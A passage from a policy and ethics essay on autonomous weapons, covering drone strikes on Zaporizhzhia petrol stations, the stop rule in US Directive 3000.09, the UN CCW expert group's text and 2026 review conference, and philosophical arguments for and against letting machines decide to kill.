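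Castellanos-Jankiewicz also asks who intended the deaths, since the operators selected a category of target and not a victim, and he doubts that current law could hold anyone to account. This objection is weaker here than for a weapon that roams over a wide area, because investigators say the crew chose a particular petrol station in a city. The crew could expect people to be there, and bystander deaths are a foreseeable result of blowing up a propane tank, however well the drone flies.

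The crew did not have to make this attack either, since the petrol station posed no threat to anyone and they could have kept the drone on the ground. The strike was part of a campaign. *Russia’s new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials counted more than 200 fuel stations hit in June and July, and 54 strikes on stations in Zaporizhzhia over 24 days. The city's acting mayor said the stations had no military significance. If so, the attack was unlawful when the crew launched the drone, and a better drone would only have carried it out more accurately. Viktor Kevliuk, a Ukrainian defence expert quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026), thinks the campaign was aimed mainly at civilians but also at fuel for front-line areas. An attacker might therefore argue that a station supplying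 the army was a military objective, but the attacker would still have to verify that for each station and weigh the expected harm to its customers.

Some time before the drone reached the station, it could no longer be stopped permissibly. UNIAN gives the top speed of a newer Molniya as 120 kilometres an hour, or 33 metres a second. If the fatal drone flew that fast and had to cross 3 kilometres of built-up streets, it could only have crashed near buildings and people during the last 90 seconds. In that case, the last place it could permissibly have stopped was the edge of the city. A drone with no link could have stopped there only if somebody had programmed it to, for example by making it turn back unless its camera showed a clear path above the roofs and nobody on the forecourt.

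The fuze offers a later chance to reduce the harm. If it armed the warhead only after the software had found the target and nothing stood between the target and the drone, a drone that hit a wall on the way would not explode. An unexploded warhead of up to 10 kilograms beside an apartment building would still be dangerous, but the people sheltering below might have survived.

These measures depend on an attacker who wants to spare civilians. Residents of Zaporizhzhia cannot count on that, and the city's defences now include about 240 miles of netting and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. How well the sheets protect people depends on what Russian programmers designed the software to do when it cannot find a propane tank. A drone programmed to break off and fly back to open country would harm nobody. If it is programmed to attack the next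 best match, the sheets may divert it from the propane tank to a parked tanker lorry with its driver inside.

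## Rules that require a weapon to stop: the US directive and the United Nations talks

A drone that has lost its link can turn back at the edge of a city only if somebody has programmed it to. The US military's written policy requires its weapons to stop when they reach certain limits. In September 2026, the members of a United Nations weapons convention agreed on provisions for a possible international instrument on autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether it would be legally binding.

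### The stop rule in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 (2023) is internal US Department of Defense policy, so the department can rewrite it. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define which level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

The US directive requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

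On a natural reading, the weapon must predict whether it can finish an engagement within its limits. It must stop once it no longer can, which may be well before it reaches those limits.

The directive sets no numerical limit on time or area. A commander can comply whether he intends a munition to search 10 square kilometres for half an hour or a whole province for nine hours, although in the second case he would find it much harder to show that he had used the weapon with appropriate care.

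The directive requires testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence", rather than a guarantee, that the weapon will stop in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. It does not give a figure for sufficient confidence, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The controls must also show trained operators what they have to do and what the weapon will do by itself, report the weapon's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display of this information might have prevented the accidental Patriot launch in Hawley's account.

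### An invented search for rocket launchers

Suppose an American unit sends a loitering munition to look for a certain model of enemy rocket launcher. The commander gives it an area 4 kilometres square and a deadline of 14:30, and programs it not to strike if another vehicle is within 50 metres of the target. The directive classes the munition as autonomous because it selects which launcher to attack, and a model of vehicle is too general to count as a specific group of targets selected by an operator.

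The table applies the stop rule to five situations that the munition might meet.

| Situation | What the stop rule requires | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher stands alone in a field at 14:10 | Nothing, so the munition may attack without asking | Whether to let the munition choose its target at all |
| A launcher 300 metres inside the boundary drives towards it at 15 metres a second, and the munition needs 25 seconds to reach it | Break off or ask, because the launcher will cross the boundary in 20 seconds | Whether to extend the area |
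| The same happens while the link is jammed | Break off, because no operator can reply | Whether the munition then looks for another launcher |
| A bus parks 30 metres from a launcher | Break off or ask, because of the 50-metre limit | Whether to set such a limit in the first place |
| The munition is ready to begin a 12-second dive at 14:29:50 | Break off or ask, because it would hit 2 seconds after the deadline | Whether to allow a few more seconds |

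Whether the munition turns away from the bus depends partly on the limits the commander sets. If he had set no limit on nearby vehicles, the munition could finish the attack within its time and area, and the stop rule might not apply. The law of war and the directive's separate requirement to use weapons with appropriate care would still bind him, but the munition would have no instruction to turn away. Even with the limit, it would have to detect the bus in order to turn away.

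A munition that breaks off its attack on a launcher near the boundary may continue its mission and look for another launcher until 14:30. After that, it can no longer complete any attack in time, but it is still in the air with a live warhead. The directive does not specify whether it should then fly home, crash in a field or destroy itself, so the designer has to choose, and the commander has to know what the designer chose.

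Asking the operator also takes time, and the munition must not continue until it has an answer. A munition that is still circling can wait, at the risk that the launcher escapes. In a dive, it must ask early enough to pull up if the operator says no or does not answer.

### When a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact

Under the 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link, for example because of jamming, may continue only towards targets that an operator has already selected. This restriction comes from the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, not from a separate rule.

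A manufacturer might want such a munition to start choosing its own targets whenever jamming begins. The munition would then have an autonomous mode, and its owner would need the approvals for autonomous weapons even if operators expected to use that mode rarely. Once senior officials had approved it, the munition would not have to stop just because it lost the link.

Designers must still plan for jamming, because the directive lists it among the causes of failure, along with software errors and poor communications, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

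### The senior review, its exceptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

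Before development, reviewers must verify that the design includes the stop rule and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they examine the test results, the training and the legal review. Tests must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended. The weapon needs a new review if later changes to its software, targets or intended surroundings take it outside its approval.

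The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles by attacking equipment ("materiel targets") during "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than the defenders can deal with one at a time. The Phalanx qualifies for this exemption when it fires at a supersonic missile. A single slow missile that the crew have tracked for 48 seconds is a less obvious case, because the directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds.

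The exemption waives only the senior review. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that follows the stop rule, and the department must document why each one is exempt. Commanders may not use them for other purposes without the full approval. For example, a unit could not use a gun exempted only for shooting down missiles to choose targets in an attack on a village.

Treating defence differently is reasonable when people will die if the gun fires late. But another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, which may have nobody aboard. Unless the vehicle is protecting people, holding fire may mean losing only a machine, so saving lives is a weaker reason for this exemption.

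In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon. The stop rule would still apply because it appears in a different part of the directive, and so would the requirement for realistic testing. But no panel of senior officials would have checked whether the weapon met either requirement.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year afterwards.

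The memorandum does not specify which provisions should change. It criticizes earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy" on military AI and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean a shorter senior review. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that nobody can contact would hardly meet that definition, so an update that follows the memorandum could speed up approvals while keeping or even strengthening the stop rule.

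Under another clause, if American forces depend on an AI system, no company may be able to disable it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not keep a private emergency switch for its weapon, even if it thought the armed forces were misusing it.

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to the defence secretary. He warned that any update that greatly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An accident in an allied country might lead its government to close bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could exploit that by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. Gallego asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their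 territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

He wrote his letter before there was a new text to criticise, so it is a warning about haste. The friendly-fire cases in Kuwait and the Red Sea lend some support to his warning. They support keeping the testing and stop requirements more strongly than keeping the senior review, because a Patriot defending a base against ballistic missiles would probably be exempt from that review.

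The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The stop requirements in the 2023 text are therefore the latest public ones. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some new guidance may be secret.

### The expert group's text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which the protocol on landmines is attached. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty.

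The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the Dutch chair's summary listed a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 member states had agreed.

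The group did not release the text immediately, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). An earlier draft, dated 18 December 2025, shows in detail how it approached the problem of stopping. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the expert group's initials, states should take these measures:

- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects.
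- They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- They should ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.
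- They should operate it under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations.

The word "should" makes these measures weaker than the draft's prohibitions. One of them forbids using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A state that set no time limit would be ignoring a recommendation, but it would break this prohibition only if nobody could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects to that standard.

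The "and/or" would also let a state choose a self-destruct timer and leave out any way to call the weapon off. Anyone who came near before the timer ran out would then depend on the limits on area and target for protection.

States weakened the draft before adopting it. By July 2026, it no longer limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore that limit because other objects may stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes.

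The text lost more provisions during the last session. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version lacks the earlier references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

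Two of those deletions directly affect whether a weapon stops. A time limit protects people only if the weapon reliably obeys it. A rule about use can forbid a commander to launch a munition that has no way to stop, but a rule about design would require the manufacturer to build one in. The US directive already requires reliable AI and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, so if the United States objected to those words in Geneva, it was presumably because it did not want them in an international text.

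The requirement for human judgement stayed in the text, but its meaning remains open. Hours before the adoption, Turkey said that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant, direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. In its view, a weapon may also perform functions, including protecting itself, within limits that a human has already authorised. Those limits matter because a weapon that fires in self-defence may kill people to save a machine.

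The chair also explained that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The US directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous by its intended use. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose operators always choose for it, might therefore count as autonomous under the UN text and semi-autonomous under the US directive. The UN approach is safer in one respect, because an operator under pressure can change within seconds how he uses a drone.

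### The vote and the review conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. According to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews, 163 states supported it. The resolution put pressure on the convention's members but could not require them to negotiate.

They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) announced that it, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted a new protocol within a year.

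In the early hours of 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. In 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Agreeing to negotiate a treaty would have meant accepting that there should be one, but these states agreed only to develop an instrument that might not be binding.

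Russia had explained its position at the preparatory meeting in September. It considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, sees no convincing case for further restrictions, and thinks autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how. The weakness is that a state could then count a single decision at launch as control, even for a munition that searches for hours.

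The United States also opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews and the Swiss broadcaster RTS, whose report Yeni Şafak carried. Neither report explains why. The US directive already specifies what a weapon must do when it reaches its limits, so the United States probably objects more to a treaty than to the idea that weapons should stop.

The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It opposes weapons that target people partly on moral grounds, but its working paper also argues that such weapons would often endanger soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and could spread to police forces and criminals.

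Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the convention's members (70 of 128). Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 at the conference. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The convention works by consensus, so the same few states can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join a treaty made there.

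### When the limits are reached and a threat remains

Suppose the munition from the earlier example finds a launcher at 14:29:50, and the launcher is about to fire on a barracks where 40 soldiers are asleep. The munition would hit the launcher 2 seconds after the deadline.

Under the US directive, the weapon must break off unless an operator tells it to continue, even if a threat remains. But the limits follow the commander's intentions, so the directive would have let him give the weapon until 14:40 to stop any launcher preparing to fire, provided he decided this beforehand.

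The UN draft of December 2025 leads to much the same result, though it does not specify what a weapon should do on reaching a limit. The limits define what the weapon may do on its own, and it may not significantly change its own mission, so it could not extend its own time limit. A person would have to authorise the attack, either before launch or at that moment. If the September text kept these measures, they are still only recommendations.

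Neither text requires anyone to deal with the launcher after the munition turns away. This is usually tolerable in an attack, because the unit may have artillery or another drone, and the soldiers can take shelter. The munition should at least report the launcher's position before it leaves, if the link works.

The same rules can be dangerous on a ship. A navy might follow the UN draft's advice to limit the number of engagements by letting a Phalanx fire at four missiles before an operator has to renew its permission. If it fires at each for 3 seconds, it uses 900 of its 1,550 rounds. Suppose a fifth missile is close behind, and the gun must open fire on it within 5 seconds. The operator can renew the permission in time if that takes 3.5 seconds, but not if checking the target takes 8. In the second case, the gun would stop with 650 rounds left and a missile about to hit the ship. The US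 directive would produce the same result if the commander had set the same limit.

A navy can avoid this by choosing limits that do not expire in the middle of an attack. For example, automatic mode could end after an hour unless the gun is tracking a missile, and then continue for up to 2 more minutes. Both texts leave room for such an exception because a person has written it in advance. But a false track, such as the cloud of chaff that USS Jarrett's gun fired at, could keep the gun active.

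The exception should not extend to every limit. The one-hour limit is partly a precaution, and exceeding it by 2 minutes adds little danger. But if the crew have closed a sector because a ferry is in it, firing into that sector could kill the passengers. The US directive applies the same stop rule to both limits, and the UN draft does not distinguish between them either. Whoever programs the gun therefore has to mark which limits it may exceed when a missile is coming, but neither text requires this.

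## The proposal to forbid machines from deciding to kill people: arguments for and against

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban outright any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people directly. The ICRC's 2026 position paper gives only legal reasons, but Peter Maurer, as president of the ICRC, also cited "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as grounds for the ban on targeting people. Some of these considerations would still apply to a machine that followed the law perfectly.

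### Unpredictable weapons

The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output nobody can predict to firing blind. International law already forbids weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective. That rule may cover software that keeps learning after activation and complex swarms, which can behave collectively in ways nobody programmed. The ban would cover use as well as design. A commander who understood a weapon well enough to use it in a desert would still break the ban by sending it into a city without knowing what might trigger it there.

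Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. He considers it reckless to use an inherently unpredictable weapon in most of the places where states have recently fought, though perhaps not in very remote ones. For example, an autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, or a robot might learn to treat all children as threats because one threw a rock at it. He also asks how anyone would switch off such a submarine after the war if nobody knew where it was.

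Good test results are weaker evidence that a weapon is reliable when an enemy can change the conditions. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that regulators have to judge some drugs by their side effects across many patients, because one patient's hallucinations prove little. An armed force could similarly approve a weapon after thousands of trials without understanding how it works. But an enemy will look for whatever makes the weapon fail, whereas nobody is trying to make the drug fail. The ICRC lists hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

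Predictability is also necessary for avoiding forced choices. In the truck example, an engineer could calculate how much clear road the munition needed only because its turning time was known. If a weapon's next action is unpredictable, engineers cannot calculate the last point at which it can permissibly stop.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC objects on legal grounds to machines targeting people because a person's status depends on context. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he is stealing for personal gain but loses it during the theft if he is helping the enemy, and both thefts would look the same on camera. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrendering or wounded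 soldiers might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

This is why the ICRC would treat people differently from tanks and other objects that stay military. But an autonomous weapon banned from attacking people directly could still destroy a tank with four people inside. If the moral objection is that a machine should not select who dies, it seems to apply to the tank crew too. The ICRC (2021) acknowledged this difficulty by quoting its earlier ethics report, which suggested that moral concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

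Some targets are hard to classify. Simpson and Müller suggest that robots could patrol areas where the armed group Islamic State operates and attack only pickup trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. The ICRC warns that a weapon aimed at trucks used by soldiers might strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A mounted gun makes a military truck easier to recognize, but software might mistake a length of pipe for a gun. Whether such patrols are acceptable depends on how often software makes that mistake, which somebody would have to measure.

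The ICRC argues that bans work best when they are adopted before a weapon is widely used, and cites the ban on blinding lasers. If the account of the test near Bakhmut is correct, somebody has already used an autonomous weapon against people, but such weapons do not yet appear to be common.

### The case for letting machines decide

The main moral argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer people unlawfully. Arkin points out that a robot can wait before firing. It also cannot panic or want revenge. If it recognises targets at least as well as a soldier does, it should make fewer mistakes.

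A person operating a weapon remotely is not in danger either. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot 20 of every 1,000 drivers they stop, 15 of them out of fear. Remote operators would avoid those 15 mistakes but make 3 new ones because they see less through a camera, so they would wrongly shoot 8. An autonomous gun that wrongly shot 12 would be better than the frightened soldiers but worse than the remote operators. Preventing mistakes caused by fear is therefore a reason to move people out of danger, but they can still decide whether to shoot.

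The autonomous gun has to make fewer than 8 mistakes to outperform the remote operators, so the argument depends on how well the gun recognises targets, which its supporters have to demonstrate in realistic conditions. Even if they can, the armed force might do better to let the software advise the operator. That would combine two sources of judgement, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that many operators would simply follow the advice.

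Remote operation also needs a working link and enough time, and a crew facing a supersonic missile would not have the time. Neither of the ICRC's bans would prevent a gun that behaves predictably from shooting down the missile. The ban on targeting people could still have a drawback. Suppose a fighter aims a rocket at an armoured vehicle and will fire in 2 seconds. The ban would prevent a gun on the vehicle from shooting him automatically. The vehicle's defences could still try to shoot down the rocket once it is launched, but they might miss.

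### Who is responsible for a machine's killings?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender, and asked who should stand trial. As Simpson and Müller set out his argument, the designers are not responsible because they cannot control a machine built to learn. Neither is the commander, who is in much the same position as an officer whose subordinate disobeys. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. If it could, its own life might matter, and sending it in place of a soldier would then save nothing. Sparrow thinks killing in war is permissible only if somebody can be responsible for it, so he concludes that such weapons are impermissible.

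Simpson and Müller reply that handing a dangerous task to something incompetent is negligent. The leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, who abducted and armed children in central Africa, are responsible for the killings those children committed. Leveringhaus agrees that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon knowingly impose a risk on others. He adds that a state can pay compensation for a killing it did not order, as the United States did after one of its soldiers left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians.

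These replies work well when somebody has been careless, but a careful commander's weapon may also kill a civilian. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may then be to blame. They compare this with a sound bridge that collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years. Engineers must build bridges to a reasonable standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level, but no bridge can withstand everything. Similarly, they argue, it could be permissible to use a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. The victim would have had a right not to be attacked, but it would not follow that anyone had acted wrongly.

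Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The robots must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. To show why the total number of deaths is not enough, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. The table compares two of Lenman's policies with one that Simpson and Müller add.

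| Policy | Risk after the change | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million people | 20 |
| Reduce most people's risk but raise it for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy causes fewer deaths than the first, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the sake of everyone else. The third also distributes risk unequally, but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think robots could be like the third policy, because the soldiers that robots replace would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less than before.

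This comparison treats the enemy's civilians as one group. Suppose 100,000 people live in a district where human troops would expose each of them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Robots would reduce the risk to 1 in 50,000 for 99,000 of them, but raise it to 1 in 500 for the 1,000 who drive pickup trucks. Expected deaths would fall from 10 to about 4, but the drivers' risk would be 20 times higher. Using the robots would be an example of the second policy, so a regulator would have to check the risk to each group separately.

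Their other condition, that a weapon keep the risk to civilians as low as possible, may also require more human control than their slogan "Regulate; don't ban" suggests. If a supervisor who can call off an attack would make civilians safer, a weapon without one fails that condition.

Responsibility for a forced choice depends largely on what happened earlier. In the truck example, a commander who sent the munition down a road with a blind bend would be to blame for the result. Simpson and Müller's argument implies that if he took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame. But they allow that a blameless party may owe compensation, which brings them close to Marcus's view.

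### Dignity and killing for the right reasons

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's requirement that the person have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and be accountable. An operator who merely presses a button, or who approves a new target every few seconds, would not meet this requirement.

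An idea about respect underlies this argument. Simpson and Müller discuss the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to someone must express an attitude towards him as a person. A soldier can have such an attitude even towards an enemy he kills, but a machine has no attitudes.

Armies already kill many people without considering them individually. Leveringhaus gives the example of a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions without knowing who will die. He sees no moral difference between this and a machine's choice among three enemy soldiers, since in either case the victim dies because he was a combatant in the wrong place. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots that kill, as they got used to artillery, and think killing by robot will then stop seeming disrespectful. But people can also get used to things that are wrong, so this prediction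 does not settle whether killing by robot is wrong.

Bullets and mines do not deliberate either, but somebody decides to fire a bullet at a particular place and time. A mine is more like an autonomous weapon because its victim triggers it, perhaps years after it was laid. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because they kill indiscriminately, so the ban does not prove the argument from dignity. But it does make mines a poor example of acceptable killing without deliberation.

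Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make the related argument that a soldier should kill only for the right reasons. A racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of another ethnic group may obey every rule, but we would still object to sending him. A machine cannot meet this standard because it does not act for reasons, good or bad.

Whether this makes the killing impermissible depends on a wider dispute, which Leveringhaus describes. Some philosophers judge a killing by the killer's intentions, and others by whether the victim had become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist's shot may be permissible despite his terrible motive. The people who send a machine also have reasons, which could be good. The argument is therefore most convincing when those reasons are too general to explain why this particular person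 should die.

The argument from dignity is less helpful in a forced choice. It matters most for people whom the attacker means to kill, and a gun that fires past a ferry at a missile is not aimed at the passengers. Many philosophers distinguish harm that an attacker intends from harm that he only foresees. Leveringhaus contrasts someone who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender with someone who bombs a munitions factory and unintentionally kills people nearby. The first uses his victims' deaths to achieve his goal, while the second would have achieved his even if nobody had been there. The ferry's passengers are like the people near the factory. If respecting them requires somebody to consider their lives, the captain has to do so when the ferry comes into view, because he will not have time once the missile appears.

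### Mercy and machines that refuse orders

Leveringhaus finds the arguments from responsibility and dignity unconvincing and proposes another. Soldiers have often refused to fire on an enemy, even under orders. They may have been allowed to kill him but let him live out of pity. An autonomous weapon attacks once it has selected its target, so when one is used, nobody can decide at the last moment not to fire.

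Leveringhaus does not think this justifies a complete ban. An enemy soldier has no right to mercy, so a weapon that saved many lives might be worth the loss. But he puts the burden of proof on the weapon's defenders. He also accepts that a supervisor may have almost no time to override a weapon, in which case supervised weapons have much the same fault.

Letting people decide whether to kill allows them to be merciful, but it also allows them to be cruel. A machine that followed the law exactly would never murder a prisoner, but it would also kill every lawful target it could, including a soldier asleep beside his truck. Designers could program it to spare sleeping soldiers, but they would have to choose that rule in advance, and it would not cover cases they hadn't thought of.

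Leveringhaus's argument about mercy does not help with forced choices. A soldier can show mercy only when killing someone and sparing him are both permissible, and in a forced choice neither is. The argument is also irrelevant to a gun that shoots at missiles.

Some people, including most respondents to Arkin's survey, want robots to be able to refuse unethical orders, as his governor does in a limited way when it blocks an attack. A weapon might also request more information before launch, such as a recent photograph if an order to strike a building relied on a three-year-old map. A ten-minute delay would usually matter little to an attacker, but a ship with a missile 10 seconds away has no time for such a request.

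A refusal based on programmed rules is predictable. A weapon that refused lawful orders because of its own moral judgement would be much harder to predict, and might fall under the ICRC's first ban. Commanders would also have a reason to disable its ability to refuse. An enemy might exploit either kind of refusal by making military vehicles look like ambulances.

When a machine has only bad options, refusing to fire is one of them, so a refusal is more useful before that point. A ship's gun could be designed not to enter automatic mode with a ferry in its line of fire until the captain had specified what it should do if a missile came. The captain could then decide while there was still time to move the ship.

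### Regret after a tragic choice

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that someone who has acted for the best in a tragic conflict may still rightly regret what he did. He gives the example of Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Even if Agamemnon was right to put the expedition first, we would think badly of him if he felt nothing afterwards. A machine that chose between a ship's crew and a ferry's passengers would feel nothing, even if it chose well.

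Arkin's simulated guilt makes a robot change its behaviour after a violation, as regret can do in a person. But a captain who regrets a decision may also apologise to the victims' families and ask why his ship was so close to the ferry. A navy can ensure that somebody does these things by naming an officer who must answer for whatever the gun does, but it cannot make him feel regret. He may feel little if a committee wrote the gun's instructions and he only switched it on.

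By contrast, Devitt worries that commanders may suffer too much. Soldiers can suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or allowed something they believe was wrong. She thinks commanders risk it if weapons they authorised cause unintended harm. Letting a machine choose might spare the captain some of that distress, but if he expects to feel less responsible, he may also take less care to keep away from the ferry.

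The argument from regret is about what people owe one another after a tragic choice and does not show which option was better. It is therefore a reason to name a responsible person in advance, but a weaker reason to forbid the machine from acting when no person could act in time.

### Deciding in advance or keeping the decision open

Much of this debate is about when people have to decide. The law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti object that programming a weapon fixes a decision that the law requires people to keep open. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has decided before he knows the circumstances. Lieblich and Benvenisti compare armed forces with public authorities, which must normally consider the circumstances of each case and may not commit in advance to one answer for all of them.

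Devitt argues that deciding beforehand can be more responsible than deciding in the moment, because people reason badly when rushed. She proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients specify which treatments to withhold if they later become unable to decide.

Before an operation, the commander would work through simulated situations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation down for a fast weapon, to examine each decision, and speed it up for a slow one, to avoid getting bored. The commander would then sign a directive that described the weapon, the conditions it could work in and the missions he authorised. It would also set out the legal limits, who was responsible for what, and which records the weapon had to keep. Devitt claims that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified should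 have such a directive, not that having one would make every weapon acceptable.

A ship's captain could use this process to decide what his gun should do about a ferry, and he might have an afternoon to decide instead of 3 seconds. He could learn from the timetable that the ferry crosses his route at 10:00 and 16:00 with up to 300 passengers, and plan to be somewhere else at those times. If he could not avoid the ferry, he could at least decide with a lawyer's help whether to allow the gun to fire past it.

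The directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, but leaving them might be wrong. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the vessel should do, because without an instruction to stop, it will probably sail past.

Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients did not foresee, and she warns that war is at least as confusing. But she argues that people can limit a machine to situations they can plan for, and that it will not depart from what they authorised. Lieblich and Benvenisti object to that rigidity. A medical directive guides doctors and relatives who are in the room and can see that circumstances have changed, whereas nobody is in that position when a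 drone has lost its link. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

The longer a person could have kept reconsidering an attack, the more discretion is lost by deciding in advance. An operator facing the fast missile in the earlier table has no useful discretion to lose, so Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection has little force there. But if a munition searches for nine hours, an operator who checked the area every 10 minutes would have 54 opportunities to call off the attack, and leaving the weapon unsupervised removes all of them.

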